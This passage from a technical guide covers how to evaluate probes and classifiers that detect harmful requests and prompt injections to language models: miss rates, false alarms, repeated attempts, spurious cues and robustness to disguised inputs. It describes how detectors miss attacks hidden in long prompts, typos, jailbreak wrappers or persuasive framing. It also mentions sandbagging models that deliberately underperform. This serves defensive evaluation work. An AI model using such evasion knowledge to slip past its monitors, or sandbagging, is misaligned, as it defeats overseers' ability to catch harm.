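Take a made-up test with 1,000 disguised requests. The detector leaves 500 of them unflagged. The model gives harmful help in 200 of the 1,000 conversations, and 60 of those 200 are unflagged. A report could give the failure rate as 50% (all unflagged requests), 30% (unflagged cases among the harmful replies) or 6% (unflagged harmful replies among all attempts). The 50% figure mostly counts harmless replies. The 30% figure is the detector's miss rate, which Aremu and colleagues write as

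ε = Pr[no alarm | the reply is harmful]

at a fixed false positive rate. The 6% figure describes the whole system, including the model's own refusals. If a new version of the model refused less often, the 6% could rise without any change in the detector.

Kramár and colleagues compare the reply to each disguised request with the reply that a version of Gemini without safety training gives to the original request. An attempt succeeds only if the detector raises no alarm and a grading model judges the reply at least as harmful as this baseline. An attempt therefore can't succeed just by making the request easier. Clymer and colleagues propose a similar comparison, scoring replies from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards.

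Simpler grading methods only check whether the model refused. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that existing automated methods, many of which worked this way, considerably overstated how well jailbreaks worked. Its replacement asks a language model to judge whether the reply refuses and to rate how convincing and how specific it is, each from 1 to 5. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints these questions. The instructions tell the grader to choose the higher score when in doubt, so borderline replies tend to count as more harmful.

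Automated graders often disagree about the replies that people judge to be successful attacks. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), eight automated graders judged the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models. Human labels put the success rate at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other, while the graders' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight agreed on 928 replies, nearly all of them failures, but they split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that people had labeled successes. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. When one grader scored replies from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if a 3 or above counted as success and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

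A grader can even arrive at roughly the right success rate by accident. OpenAI's moderation tool found only 13 of the 48 human-labelled successes and wrongly added 45 others. Its total of 58 gave a success rate of 5.6%, not far from the human-labelled rate of 4.6%.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) checked graders against 596 human-labelled replies. A classifier trained for the job found 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of those it called harmful were harmless. Three general language models used as graders found between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies. In the made-up test, a grader that overlooked half the harmful replies at random would leave the miss rate at 30% and cut that test's 6% figure to 3%. If the grader mostly overlooked replies that the detector had also missed, the miss rate would fall too, making the detector look better than it is. This is a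 risk when the grader and detector are related. Aremu and colleagues labelled replies partly with a model from the same Qwen family as one of the detectors they tested, and they acknowledge that the graders' blind spots may affect their results. People should therefore check a sample of the graded replies, including some that the grader called harmless.

### False alarms in real traffic

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and its detector has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The detector raises 90 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones (9,999,900 × 0.01), so fewer than one alarm in a thousand is correct. At two minutes per alarm, a person would need more than 3,300 hours to check them all.

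For half of the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 9 in a million. Whether a service needs a rate that low depends on what an alarm does. A rate of 1% may be acceptable if an alarm only starts a second automatic check, but not if it blocks the reply to the user.

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most harmful replies at a low false positive rate. Aremu and colleagues tested an ordinary activation probe on harmful requests translated into other languages. Its AUROC was 0.95, but at a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, it missed 62% of the harmful replies. A text-based detector had a lower AUROC, 0.92, but missed only 39%.

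A simple distribution of scores shows how this can happen. Let 38% of the harmful texts score higher than every harmless one, while the other 62% score higher than exactly 92% of the harmless ones. Then

AUROC = 0.38 × 1 + 0.62 × 0.92 = 0.95

With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the detector catches only the 38%. To catch the rest, it would have to flag 8% of harmless texts, which would mean 800,000 false alarms in the 10 million conversations.

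### Repeated attempts

A detector's miss rate describes one attempt, but most adversaries can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in T attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

With p = 2%, this gives 18% for 10 attempts and 87% for 100. The example claim at the start allowed success on 5% of requests with 100 attempts per request. If all requests were equally difficult and attempts were independent, the chance of success per attempt could be at most about 0.05%.

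An average success rate of 2% can also arise when 2% of the requests always succeed and the rest never do. In that case, 100 attempts at a randomly chosen request produce at least one success only 2% of the time. The tester has to repeat each request to tell these cases apart. Kramár and colleagues ran each of 100 requests 20 times, estimated p for each request, and applied the formula to each estimate before combining the results. Twenty runs per request are enough for a rough projection to ten attempts, but not to a hundred. A request with a 2% chance of success fails in all 20 runs about two-thirds of the time, and the formula then gives it no chance of ever succeeding.

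The number of attempts an adversary gets depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose the service bans an account after three flagged attempts. If p = 2%, an adversary with one account has about a 6% chance of success. With ten accounts, the chance is about 45%. Aremu and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which the adversary loses if the first harmful reply is flagged.

Counting attempts works less well for people, who may think for a day before typing anything. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring time instead. Each member of a test team tries to get the harmful requests answered, and the developer plots the hours they spend against the number of requests fulfilled. Banning testers' accounts would slow the search, so the developer only tells them when it would have banned them and adds to their hours the time a separate team needed to get around a ban. The developer can use the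 resulting curves to estimate how much work the safeguards add and compare that with the time a real adversary is likely to spend.

### What a test without failures proves

If a tester makes n independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero. The largest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and for large n the solution is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 attempts without a success, the rate is probably below 1%. This is weaker than it sounds, since a rate of 1% still gives a 63% chance of success over 100 attempts. To support a limit of 0.05% per attempt, the tester would need about 6,000 attempts without a success.

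The rule applies to false alarms too. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on 812 very long harmless prompts. One probe flagged none of them, but its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.37%, or 37,000 false alarms in 10 million conversations of that kind. Showing that a rate is below 9 in a million would take more than 330,000 harmless examples with no false alarms.

All of this assumes that future inputs resemble the test inputs, as if both were random draws from the same collection. Three hundred rewordings of the same ten requests violate this assumption, because rewordings of the same request are likely to succeed or fail together. An adversary who learns also violates it. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, and the rule of three would correctly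 put the rate below 3 in a million. But an adversary who finds the input that causes the failure can reuse it and succeed 100% of the time.

More random trials don't solve this problem. The tester has to let people or programs search for failures, then report what they found for a given amount of effort, such as "five skilled testers with full knowledge of the design found nothing in 200 hours each". Even that is weak evidence about what someone with a better idea could do. It also becomes outdated as new jailbreaks appear, which is why the AI Security Institute recommends reassessing safeguards regularly.

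### Weighted error scores

A developer who compares many detectors usually wants a single number. Kramár and colleagues reuse the weighted sum of errors with which they set their thresholds, which works out as

score = (50F + 5M + 2H) / 57

where F, M and H are the average rates of false alarms on ordinary traffic, missed attacks, and false alarms on harmless questions that resemble attacks. Lower is better. The large weight on F reflects the base rate, since nearly all traffic is ordinary. Two made-up detectors show what the score leaves out:

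| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| F: false alarms on ordinary traffic | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| M: missed attacks | 20% | 10% |
| H: false alarms on similar harmless questions | 10% | 10% |
| Score | 2.5% | 2.5% |

If 100 of 10 million conversations are attacks, detector B catches 10 more of them than A but raises about 100,000 more false alarms. The weights give both detectors the same score, so one missed attack counts as much as 10,000 false alarms. If one conversation in a thousand were an attack, B would catch 1,000 more attacks than A, and under the same weights a miss would count as much as only 100 false alarms. The weights are therefore reasonable only for a particular base rate of attacks, which the report should state.

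Averaging miss rates across sets of attacks also hides failures. An average miss rate of 20% over five sets can mean that the detector misses a fifth of each set, or that it catches everything in four sets and nothing in the fifth.

Kramár and colleagues originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 after seeing how many attacks their detectors missed. Under the original weights, a linear probe that took the mean over tokens scored 1.63%, although it missed every attack in a very long prompt and 79% of attacks on average across the five sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model used as a detector, missed only 29% on average but got a worse score, 1.78%, because it raised more false alarms. A detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 1/53, or 1.9%, under the original weights and 8.8% under the new ones. Calculating this baseline is a quick check on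 any weighted score, because it shows how much better a detector is than having none.

### What a test report must state

To judge a claim of robustness, a reader needs to know:

- the harm, and how the testers chose the requests;
- who the adversary was, what they knew about the detector, and whether they could see its alarms;
- whether they used the detector or a stand-in while making the examples, and how many attempts or hours they had for each request;
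- what happened after an alarm;
- how graders decided that a reply was harmful, and how often they agreed with people;
- the threshold, the data used to set it, and the false positive rate on ordinary traffic and on harmless texts that resemble attacks;
- the miss rate at that threshold for each set of attacks, with the number of cases;
- the date of the test and the versions of the detector and the monitored model.

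## Checking what the detector has learned to read

A classifier learns whatever separates its training examples, and harm is rarely the only thing that does. Suppose a developer collects harmful requests that are all commands and harmless requests that are all questions. In the monitored model's activations, one number h is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and another number c is 3 for a command and 0 for a question. The average harmful activation is then (1, 3) and the average harmless one is (0, 0), so the difference-of-means method gives w = (1, 3). With the boundary halfway between the two averages,

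score = h + 3c − 5

Harmful commands score 5 and harmless questions score −5, so the detector separates them perfectly. But it misses a harmful question, (1, 0), which scores −4, and flags a harmless command, (0, 3), which scores 4. The monitored model represents harm perfectly in this example, but the detector responds mostly to the form of the request because form differs more between the two groups.

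Held-out examples from the same collection wouldn't reveal the problem, since the harmful ones would be commands too. A tester can look for companion cues with five controls: a text-only baseline, matched negatives, harmlessly changed models, held-out sources, and a comparison at equal false positive rates. These controls belong before any test with an adversary, because a detector that relies on a companion cue fails whenever the cue is absent, even if no one removed it on purpose.

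### A baseline that never sees the activations

The easiest control is to train a simple classifier on the same examples without giving it the activations. If it does as well as the probe, the test can't show that the probe detects anything more than the simple classifier does.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on pairs of public datasets, one harmful and one harmless, and got accuracies above 98% on held-out examples. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, exceeded 95% on most of the same pairs.

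The baseline can be even simpler. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studies probes for detecting prompt injections in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where an AI agent handles banking, office work, Slack messages and travel bookings. In the standard evaluation, each test case is a moment just before the agent acts. A case is positive if the agent has just read injected text, and the negatives are the other such moments in the same attacked conversations. Positives and negatives therefore also differ in when they occur and in how much text the agent has just read.

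Kale and Vishwanath gave a logistic regression seven numbers, but not the words or the activations. Four of the numbers described the position in the conversation, such as the step number, and three were text lengths. The regression's AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 in applications that also appeared in training and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones, while the probes scored 0.97 to 1.00. With only the four position numbers, the regression scored 0.80 to 0.86.

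A strong baseline shows that the test is too easy, but it doesn't show which cue the probe uses. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, ran a similar check on an agent that works from screenshots and page text. On injections in text, a baseline using four numbers reached an AUROC of 1.000, while the probes reached 0.705 and 0.771, so the probes evidently weren't making full use of the same cue. One of the four numbers was the difference in length between the attacked prompt and its clean version, which a deployed detector wouldn't have.

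It is more encouraging when a text-only baseline does worse than the probe, though the probe may still use a cue that the baseline can't pick up. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes on four model families reached an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931 on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that only sound alarming. The best text-only classifier reached 0.728. On OR-Bench, which neither had trained on, the probes fell to between 0.669 and 0.840 and the text classifier to 0.640. The probes beat the text classifier in every case, but the smallest gap was only 0.03.

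### Matched negatives

A matched negative is a harmless example that resembles a harmful one in everything but the harm. Kale and Vishwanath built two kinds for each attack. A clean twin comes from the same point in a run of the same task without the injection. A look-alike keeps the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice, for example that a meeting has moved. They also tested harmless instructions to a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop.

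In applications that also appeared in training, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of clean twins, 98% of look-alikes and 90% of harmless instructions at the default threshold. They had still learned something about injections, since they ranked attacks above clean twins with a median AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 for the seven-number baseline.

Matched negatives can also go into the training data. Across six open models, adding them while keeping the same type of classifier cut false alarms on clean twins from 41–80% to 4–27%, and on look-alikes from 92–98% to 3–16%. Kale and Vishwanath also added each ingredient separately, with these median results:

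| Added to the standard training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| Clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% | 80% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| Clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Adding the same number of clean moments from other positions helped much less than adding clean twins, so the match mattered more than the amount of data. The extra data also didn't lower recall. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the training applications' normal tool outputs (the texts an agent gets back from its tools), the probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 91% without the extra data.

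A strict threshold can hide a detector's reliance on a companion cue. Most clean twins score below a threshold that flags only 1% of normal tool outputs, so a developer who tests only at that threshold may not notice that the probe responds to position. Look-alikes still reveal the classifier's reliance on formatting. At the strict threshold from the training applications, the classifier flagged 44% of look-alikes when trained without matched data and 2% when trained with it.

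The probe's type affects how much matched data it needs. If half of the harmless requests in the opening example were commands, the difference-of-means weights would become (1, 1.5), and a harmless command would still score about 0.6 above the boundary. If half of the harmful requests were also questions, the weights would become (1, 0), and the probe would use only the harm feature. Kale and Vishwanath similarly added attacks without the usual formatting, but this changed little with their classifier, a logistic regression.

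Li and colleagues applied the same idea to images. Their probe separated screenshots with a malicious banner from clean screenshots with an AUROC of 0.998. They then made gibberish banners with the same size, position, font and colour. The probe separated these from clean screenshots about as well, and the confidence interval for how well it told malicious banners from gibberish ones included chance. With only 20 pairs, this doesn't prove that the probe ignored the meaning of the text, but it does mean that they could claim only to have detected this kind of banner, not malicious content.

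A matched negative for a harmful request must keep the topic but change the person's intent. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, assembled 450 pairs of harmful and legitimate requests this way and tested difference-of-means probes on five models. The probes had been trained on ordinary public collections, where their AUROC was 0.996 to 0.999. On the main set of 70 pairs, it fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. At their original thresholds, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

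The harmful request scored higher than the harmless one in 83% to 93% of the pairs, but that doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. If the harmful and harmless requests score 3 and 2 in one pair and 1 and 0 in another, any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also flags the harmless one that scored 2. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate was 23% to 33%.

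Wang and colleagues made harmful requests harmless but kept their form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Their probes flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions. When a language model rephrased these versions to change their form, the probes flagged at most 17%. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn sentence patterns and trigger words rather than harmfulness.

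That conclusion fits the probes they trained, but the activations may still contain the information. Schwarz trained probes directly on matched pairs for three of the models, and these probes recovered the distinction. Text-only classifiers trained on the ordinary collections also got worse on the matched pairs, which again suggests that the training data is the problem. A developer whose detector fails this control should add matched examples before giving up on activations.

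Some distinctions depend on facts outside the text. Schwarz gives the example of analysing a malicious program, which may be legitimate for a security team with permission. A probe that reads only the request can't verify that permission, however well it has been trained.

### Harmlessly changed models

A detector for a model's own misbehaviour needs examples of that misbehaviour, and researchers often produce them by training a model to misbehave. This training then becomes a companion cue, because it changes the activations whether or not the model is misbehaving.

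In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell the activations of a sandbagging model, which deliberately underperforms on a test, from those of the original model. The probe then flagged 99.0% and 99.5% of the examples from two models that had only had harmless fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset), so it had learned to detect fine-tuning.

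Taking the negatives from a harmlessly fine-tuned model solved the problem within a single training run, where the false positive rate was at most 1.5%. On models from other training runs, the rate reached 65.5%. A tester therefore needs several harmlessly changed models from separate training runs, and should keep some of them out of the detector's training data. This cue can't arise if the harmful and harmless examples all come from the same unchanged model.

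### Held-out sources

Public collections of harmful prompts differ in phrasing, length and topic. Wang and colleagues trained probes on one harmful collection and tested them on two others, HarmBench and AdvBench. Across seven models, recall ranged from 0% to 31% on HarmBench and from 0% to 43% on AdvBench. The probes read only the last token, which McKenzie and colleagues found works poorly for high-stakes conversations, so other designs might have done better.

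Low recall on a new source can come from a badly placed threshold or from a poor ranking of harmful requests against safe ones. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe requests in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful ones in OR-Bench, because OR-Bench requests tended to score lower. Recalibration can fix the threshold but not the ranking, so a tester should report both AUROC on the new source and recall at the old threshold.

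For an agent, a new source can be a new application. When Kale and Vishwanath trained on two of AgentDojo's applications and tested on the other two, the probe with matched negatives still raised few false alarms, with median rates of 6% on clean twins and 10% on look-alikes. But at the default threshold it flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probe. It separated these attacks from their clean twins better than the standard probe did (AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78), but its scores were lower overall.

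The outcome also depended heavily on the monitored model. With thresholds set to flag 5% of clean twins, the probe caught 96% of the formatted attacks on one model and 31% on another. Training on a third application made little difference.

Even the choice of the better detector depended on how they set the threshold. These are the median shares of successful attacks that each detector caught in new applications:

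| Detector | 1% threshold from the training applications | 1% threshold from the new application |
|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 80% | 87% |
| Probe with matched negatives | 82% | 74% |
| Word-count classifier with matched negatives | 38% | 87% |

The word-count classifier did better than the matched probe when the threshold was set on the new application's own traffic, but much worse when it was set on the training applications. So the probe's advantage in this test was mainly that its threshold still worked in a new application. The good results in familiar applications may also be somewhat inflated, because AgentDojo reuses the same attacker's account details within an application and a detector could learn to recognise them.

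Separating sources properly also requires keeping related examples together. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) put matched pairs, rewrites of the same request and near-duplicates on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise a detector could do well on a test prompt because it had seen another version in training.

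### Equal false positive rates

A fair comparison of detectors has to hold the false positive rate constant. Mishra and colleagues followed this rule when they compared detectors with the refusals that every chat model already produces. They counted each refusal as an alarm and set each detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused.

Zhao and colleagues built one of the detectors, Latent Guard, on the harmfulness signal at the end of the user's request. It measures whether the activations point more towards the average for harmful requests or the average for harmless ones, and averages the result over all layers.

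On held-out prompts from familiar sources, every activation-based detector had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Mishra and colleagues then tested 15 open models on 2,248 requests whose wording pointed towards the wrong label. These included harmful requests written in different styles or with a persuasive justification, harmless requests containing alarming words, and requests of both kinds inside jailbreak-style wrappers. Latent Guard's median AUROC fell to 0.62. The models themselves refused a median of 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. At the same false positive rate, Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful requests.

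| Detector | Training examples per class | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | – | – | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard as published | 100 | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Latent Guard with more data | 2,000 | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Word-count classifier | 2,000 | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Linear probe | 2,000 | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Linear classifier on text embeddings | 2,000 | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Not trained for this test | 0.81 | 39.5% |

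A text embedding is a vector that a separate, smaller model computes to summarise a text. A linear classifier on these embeddings did about as well as a linear probe on the monitored model's activations, and neither clearly beat the refusals. But on requests with a persuasive justification, the probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's, and the probe did better in all 15 models. Zhao and colleagues had found Llama Guard 3 no better than Latent Guard, but here it beat the published version of Latent Guard in every model. Llama Guard 3's training data may have included some of the public prompts, however.

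The choice of harmless prompts can reverse the result. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold on plainly worded harmless prompts, the linear probe caught 72% of the persuasive harmful requests that the models had answered and 79% of the jailbreak-style ones. At the same threshold, it also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts, while the models refused only 4.5% of them, so the catch rates alone are not strong evidence that the probe detects harm the models miss.

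When they instead set the threshold on harmless prompts with alarming words, the probe's recall was 47 percentage points higher than that of the refusals, but it flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrappers. The probe had learned to ignore alarming words, which were common in its harmless training examples, but it still reacted to the wrappers. A comparison at equal false positive rates is therefore informative only with a description of the harmless prompts used to measure those rates.

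### A detector that copies the refusal

One version of Latent Guard did beat the refusals. When it read the end of the whole input, just before the reply, it caught 44% of the harmful prompts. If a model refuses a share r of harmful prompts, and the detector flags a share k of those and a share a of the ones the model answers, its gain over the refusals is

gain = (1 − r)a − r(1 − k)

With the median values r = 0.32, k = 0.94 and a = 0.18, the calculated gain is 0.68 × 0.18 − 0.32 × 0.06, or about 0.10. The actual median gain was 0.07, because combining the separate medians of r, k and a across models doesn't give the exact median gain.

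To find out whether this version read harm or the model's coming refusal, Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. For models A and B, let π_A be the AUROC with which A's detector separates the prompts that A refused from those that A answered, and define π_B in the same way. Their statistic is

Π = π_A + π_B − 1

B answered exactly the prompts that A refused, so if both detectors gave the same scores, π_B would be 1 − π_A and Π would be 0. A positive Π means that each detector's scores follow its own model's decisions. On the reworded prompts, Latent Guard's Π was 0.05 at the end of the request and 0.42 just before the reply. Π was 0.49 when the score was the probability that the model's reply would open with a typical refusal word.

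So the better version mostly read the model's decision. It can give early warning of a refusal, but it's a poor independent check, because a prompt that persuades the model not to refuse will tend to lower the detector's score too. The pattern held across the 38 combinations of detector, training set and reading position that they tested, and every combination that clearly beat the refusals had a Π of at least 0.25. They didn't test attention probes or detectors that combine many positions, which might behave differently.

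The figures in this comparison are less precise than they look. Each model's threshold depended on only about 24 flagged harmless prompts, and the researchers identified refusals by searching replies for stock phrases. A language model judged 135 replies to harmful prompts that this search had counted as answers, and found harmful help in only 13. Many of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. The models therefore resisted more than 32% of the harmful prompts, which makes Latent Guard's 23% look worse. Much of the apparent gain just before the reply also came from refusals that the phrase search had missed.

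## Testing on shifted and disguised inputs

A detector that does respond to harm can still fail on inputs unlike its training data, such as very long prompts, messages full of typos, or requests disguised by a jailbreak. Developers usually test for this with several fixed sets of examples, each of which differs from the training data in a known way.

### Building the test sets

A developer needs examples to train the detector, set its threshold and measure its errors, and the examples for each step should come from a different source. A threshold fitted to the test source would hide any general drop in the detector's scores on that source. The developer should also report results separately for each kind of shift.

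Kramár and colleagues built nine test sets for their probes, which are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In this table, "yes" means that the data used to train the probes or set their thresholds included examples of the same kind, but never the same prompts.

| Test set | In the training data? | Used to set the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| *Harmless* | | |
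| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Short questions that resemble attacks | Yes | No |
| Conversations that resemble attacks | Yes | No |
| Very long ordinary prompts | No | No |
| *Harmful* | | |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Yes | No |
| Attacks in very long prompts | No | No |
| Short attacks with known jailbreaks | No | No |
| "Adaptive red teaming" | No | No |

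The ordinary prompts used for training came from one Google product, and those used to set the threshold and to test came from another. The threshold set left out coding requests, while the test set contained only coding requests.

The long prompts contain a short request among large amounts of code, and the harmless ones average more than 900,000 tokens. The team started with 2,147 long attack prompts and kept 436. It removed the other 1,711 because their requests also appeared in the short training data, so a probe might have caught them by recognising a familiar request.

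Some of the test sets provide much stronger evidence than others. There were 33,132 ordinary prompts but only 431 in the "adaptive red teaming" set. The published false positive rates for harmless conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so that set probably held just 61 conversations, and misclassifying one more would raise the rate by 1.6 percentage points. The 17,108 jailbreak prompts are also less varied than a set that size could be, because the team made them by applying a list of jailbreaks to fewer than a thousand requests.

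### How the probe designs compared

All the probes read the layer halfway through the model. The simplest is linear and averages over tokens. The others first pass each activation through a small neural network, which turns the activation of token j into a shorter vector yⱼ, and they differ in how they combine the results. One design, MultiMax, has several sets of weights v₁, v₂ and so on, called heads. It takes the highest token score for each head and adds them up:

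score = maxⱼ(v₁·yⱼ) + maxⱼ(v₂·yⱼ) + …

The design that the team selected for further work combines an attention probe with a sliding window. For each window of ten tokens it computes an average, weighted by the attention probe's learned weights αⱼ,

window score = Σ αⱼ(v·yⱼ) / Σ αⱼ

and it uses the highest window score in the text. The team also ran AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs. For comparison, the team gave three Gemini models a written instruction to classify the same prompts.

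The table gives false positive rates for the harmless sets and miss rates for the harmful ones. For "Attention, maximum", the team trained a probe with attention weights and then switched it to the MultiMax rule for the test. The last row is the published weighted error, in which false positives on ordinary traffic count most.

| Test set | Linear, mean | Attention | Attention, maximum | Selected probe | AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
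|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.3% | 1.88% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Similar short questions | 11.41% | 10.07% | 17.45% | 6.71% | 5.37% | 14.09% |
| Similar conversations | 8.20% | 3.28% | 70.49% | 11.48% | 6.56% | 19.67% |
| Long ordinary prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 43.97% | 1.23% | 1.72% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.35% | 8.58% | 9.74% | 8.58% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.32% | 35.91% | 2.70% | 26.25% | 32.05% | 13.51% |
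| Long attacks | 99.13% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.03% | 4.76% | 6.06% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.40% | 0.8% | 2.41% | 11.28% | 8.74% |
| "Adaptive red teaming" | 47.56% | 43.39% | 3.94% | 42.46% | 27.61% | 20.65% |
| Weighted error | 6.18% | 3.53% | 21.93% | 2.64% | 2.53% | 2.04% |

The linear probe missed 99.13% of attacks in long prompts and 70.48% of known jailbreaks, compared with 3.03% and 2.41% for the selected probe. The plain attention probe did as well as the selected probe on known jailbreaks but still missed 87.88% of long attacks, so the sliding window mainly helped with long prompts. The linear probe might have done better with different training settings. On a group of public datasets, the team's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for an earlier logistic regression, and the team attributes the gap to settings chosen for larger probes.

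The attention probe with the maximum rule did best on the attacks, missing just 3.94% of the hardest set, but it also flagged 44% of long ordinary prompts and 70% of harmless conversations about security. Its threshold came from short texts, where a single stray high score is much less likely.

AlphaEvolve's result on long prompts is a weaker test of generalisation than the selected probe's, because AlphaEvolve had used some long prompts to select designs. The team trained the final version only on the usual data.

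Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, though it took far more resources, as described earlier. The probe's miss rate on long attacks fell from 87.88% to 1.34%. The benefit was mostly limited to long attacks, as the probe still missed 29% of multi-turn attacks and 36% of the "adaptive red teaming" set. The ordinary training mixture contained only 41 multi-turn attacks among 3,175 examples, which may be one reason these attacks remained difficult for most of the probes.

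The plain attention probe missed nearly nine in ten attacks in long prompts, but a test without any shift would have favoured it. On public classification tasks whose training and test texts came from the same source, it scored at or near the top, slightly ahead of the sliding-window design.

### Random seeds and the threshold

A probe's training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. Kramár and colleagues trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the seed that gave the lowest weighted error on the threshold-setting data. This lowered the weighted test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, though the median reduction was only 0.3 points. The choice of design mattered much more. With a typical seed, the weighted error was 6.4% for the linear probe and below 3% for the best designs.

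The best seed on the threshold-setting data was often not the best on the test sets. For the attention probe, the chosen seed had a weighted error of 3.5%, while the best of the 100 seeds had 1.8%. A developer could have reported the lower figure only by using the test results to choose the seed. The gap also suggests that performance on short prompts does not predict performance on the shifted sets well.

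The team repeatedly resampled the seeds and selected the best again to see how much luck was involved. The selected design beat the linear and attention probes in more than 99% of these comparisons, but it beat AlphaEvolve's design in only 51%. The published error bars show how much the result would vary with new seeds for probes, and the uncertainty from a limited number of test prompts for the prompted language models.

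Changing the threshold affected results on the hardest set more than most design changes did. When the team gave missed attacks less weight when setting the threshold, the selected design's false positive rate on ordinary prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.21%, but its miss rate on the "adaptive red teaming" set rose from 42.46% to 69.61%.

### The "adaptive red teaming" set

The selected probe missed 42.46% of this set, compared with 20.65% for the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. These miss rates weren't measured at equal false positive rates. Flash wrongly flagged about twice as many of the short harmless questions about security as the probe did, but fewer ordinary prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, flagged fewer harmless security questions than Flash and missed 33.87% of the set.

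Despite its name, the set doesn't meet the stricter definition of an adaptive test, because a language model rewrote each harmful request only once, without seeing a detector's decision. The team first built a version with feedback over several turns, but dropped it because it did no better than repeating the first turn the same number of times. Feedback still influenced the final set indirectly, because the team tuned the general rewriting instruction by its success rate, and an attempt counts as a success only if it gets past a detector.

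The 42.46% miss rate is therefore for one automated way of disguising requests, and an adversary might achieve a higher one. Similarly, one feedback procedure did not beat simple repetition, but a more skilled adversary might still benefit from feedback.

### Ordinary typing errors

Some inputs shift without anyone trying to evade a detector. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, tested whether common typing errors affect probes that detect malicious prompts. They trained the probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations for 168,440 texts, about a third of them malicious, from 29 public datasets.

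The first test added an average of 3.3 small errors, such as a neighbouring letter or a wrong punctuation mark, to each message, mostly near the end. For a linear probe that reads only the last token of the user's message, recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The 85.4% figure already uses a new threshold set on the misspelled texts, so recalibration can't recover the loss.

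A typo mostly changes the direction of the activation at its own token, by an average of 43° to 56° across three models, and hardly changes its length. If an activation of length R turns by an angle θ, it moves a distance of

2R sin(θ/2)

A turn of 50° moves the activation by 85% of its length. The effect fades over the following tokens and is below 15% of its original size after about ten. A typo ten tokens before the end turned the final activation by only 4.7°, which moves it by about 8% of its length. Only movement along the probe's weights changes the score, but a probe that reads a single token near several errors is clearly vulnerable to them.

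The second test was deliberately extreme, with a typo in every second word. The table shows how many percentage points of recall each probe lost at a 1% false positive rate.

| What the probe reads | Errors near the end | Errors throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the message | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Mean over the whole message, with a small network | 0.3 | 16.8 |
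| Whole message, attention weights | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Whole message, MultiMax | 0.5 | 3.9 |

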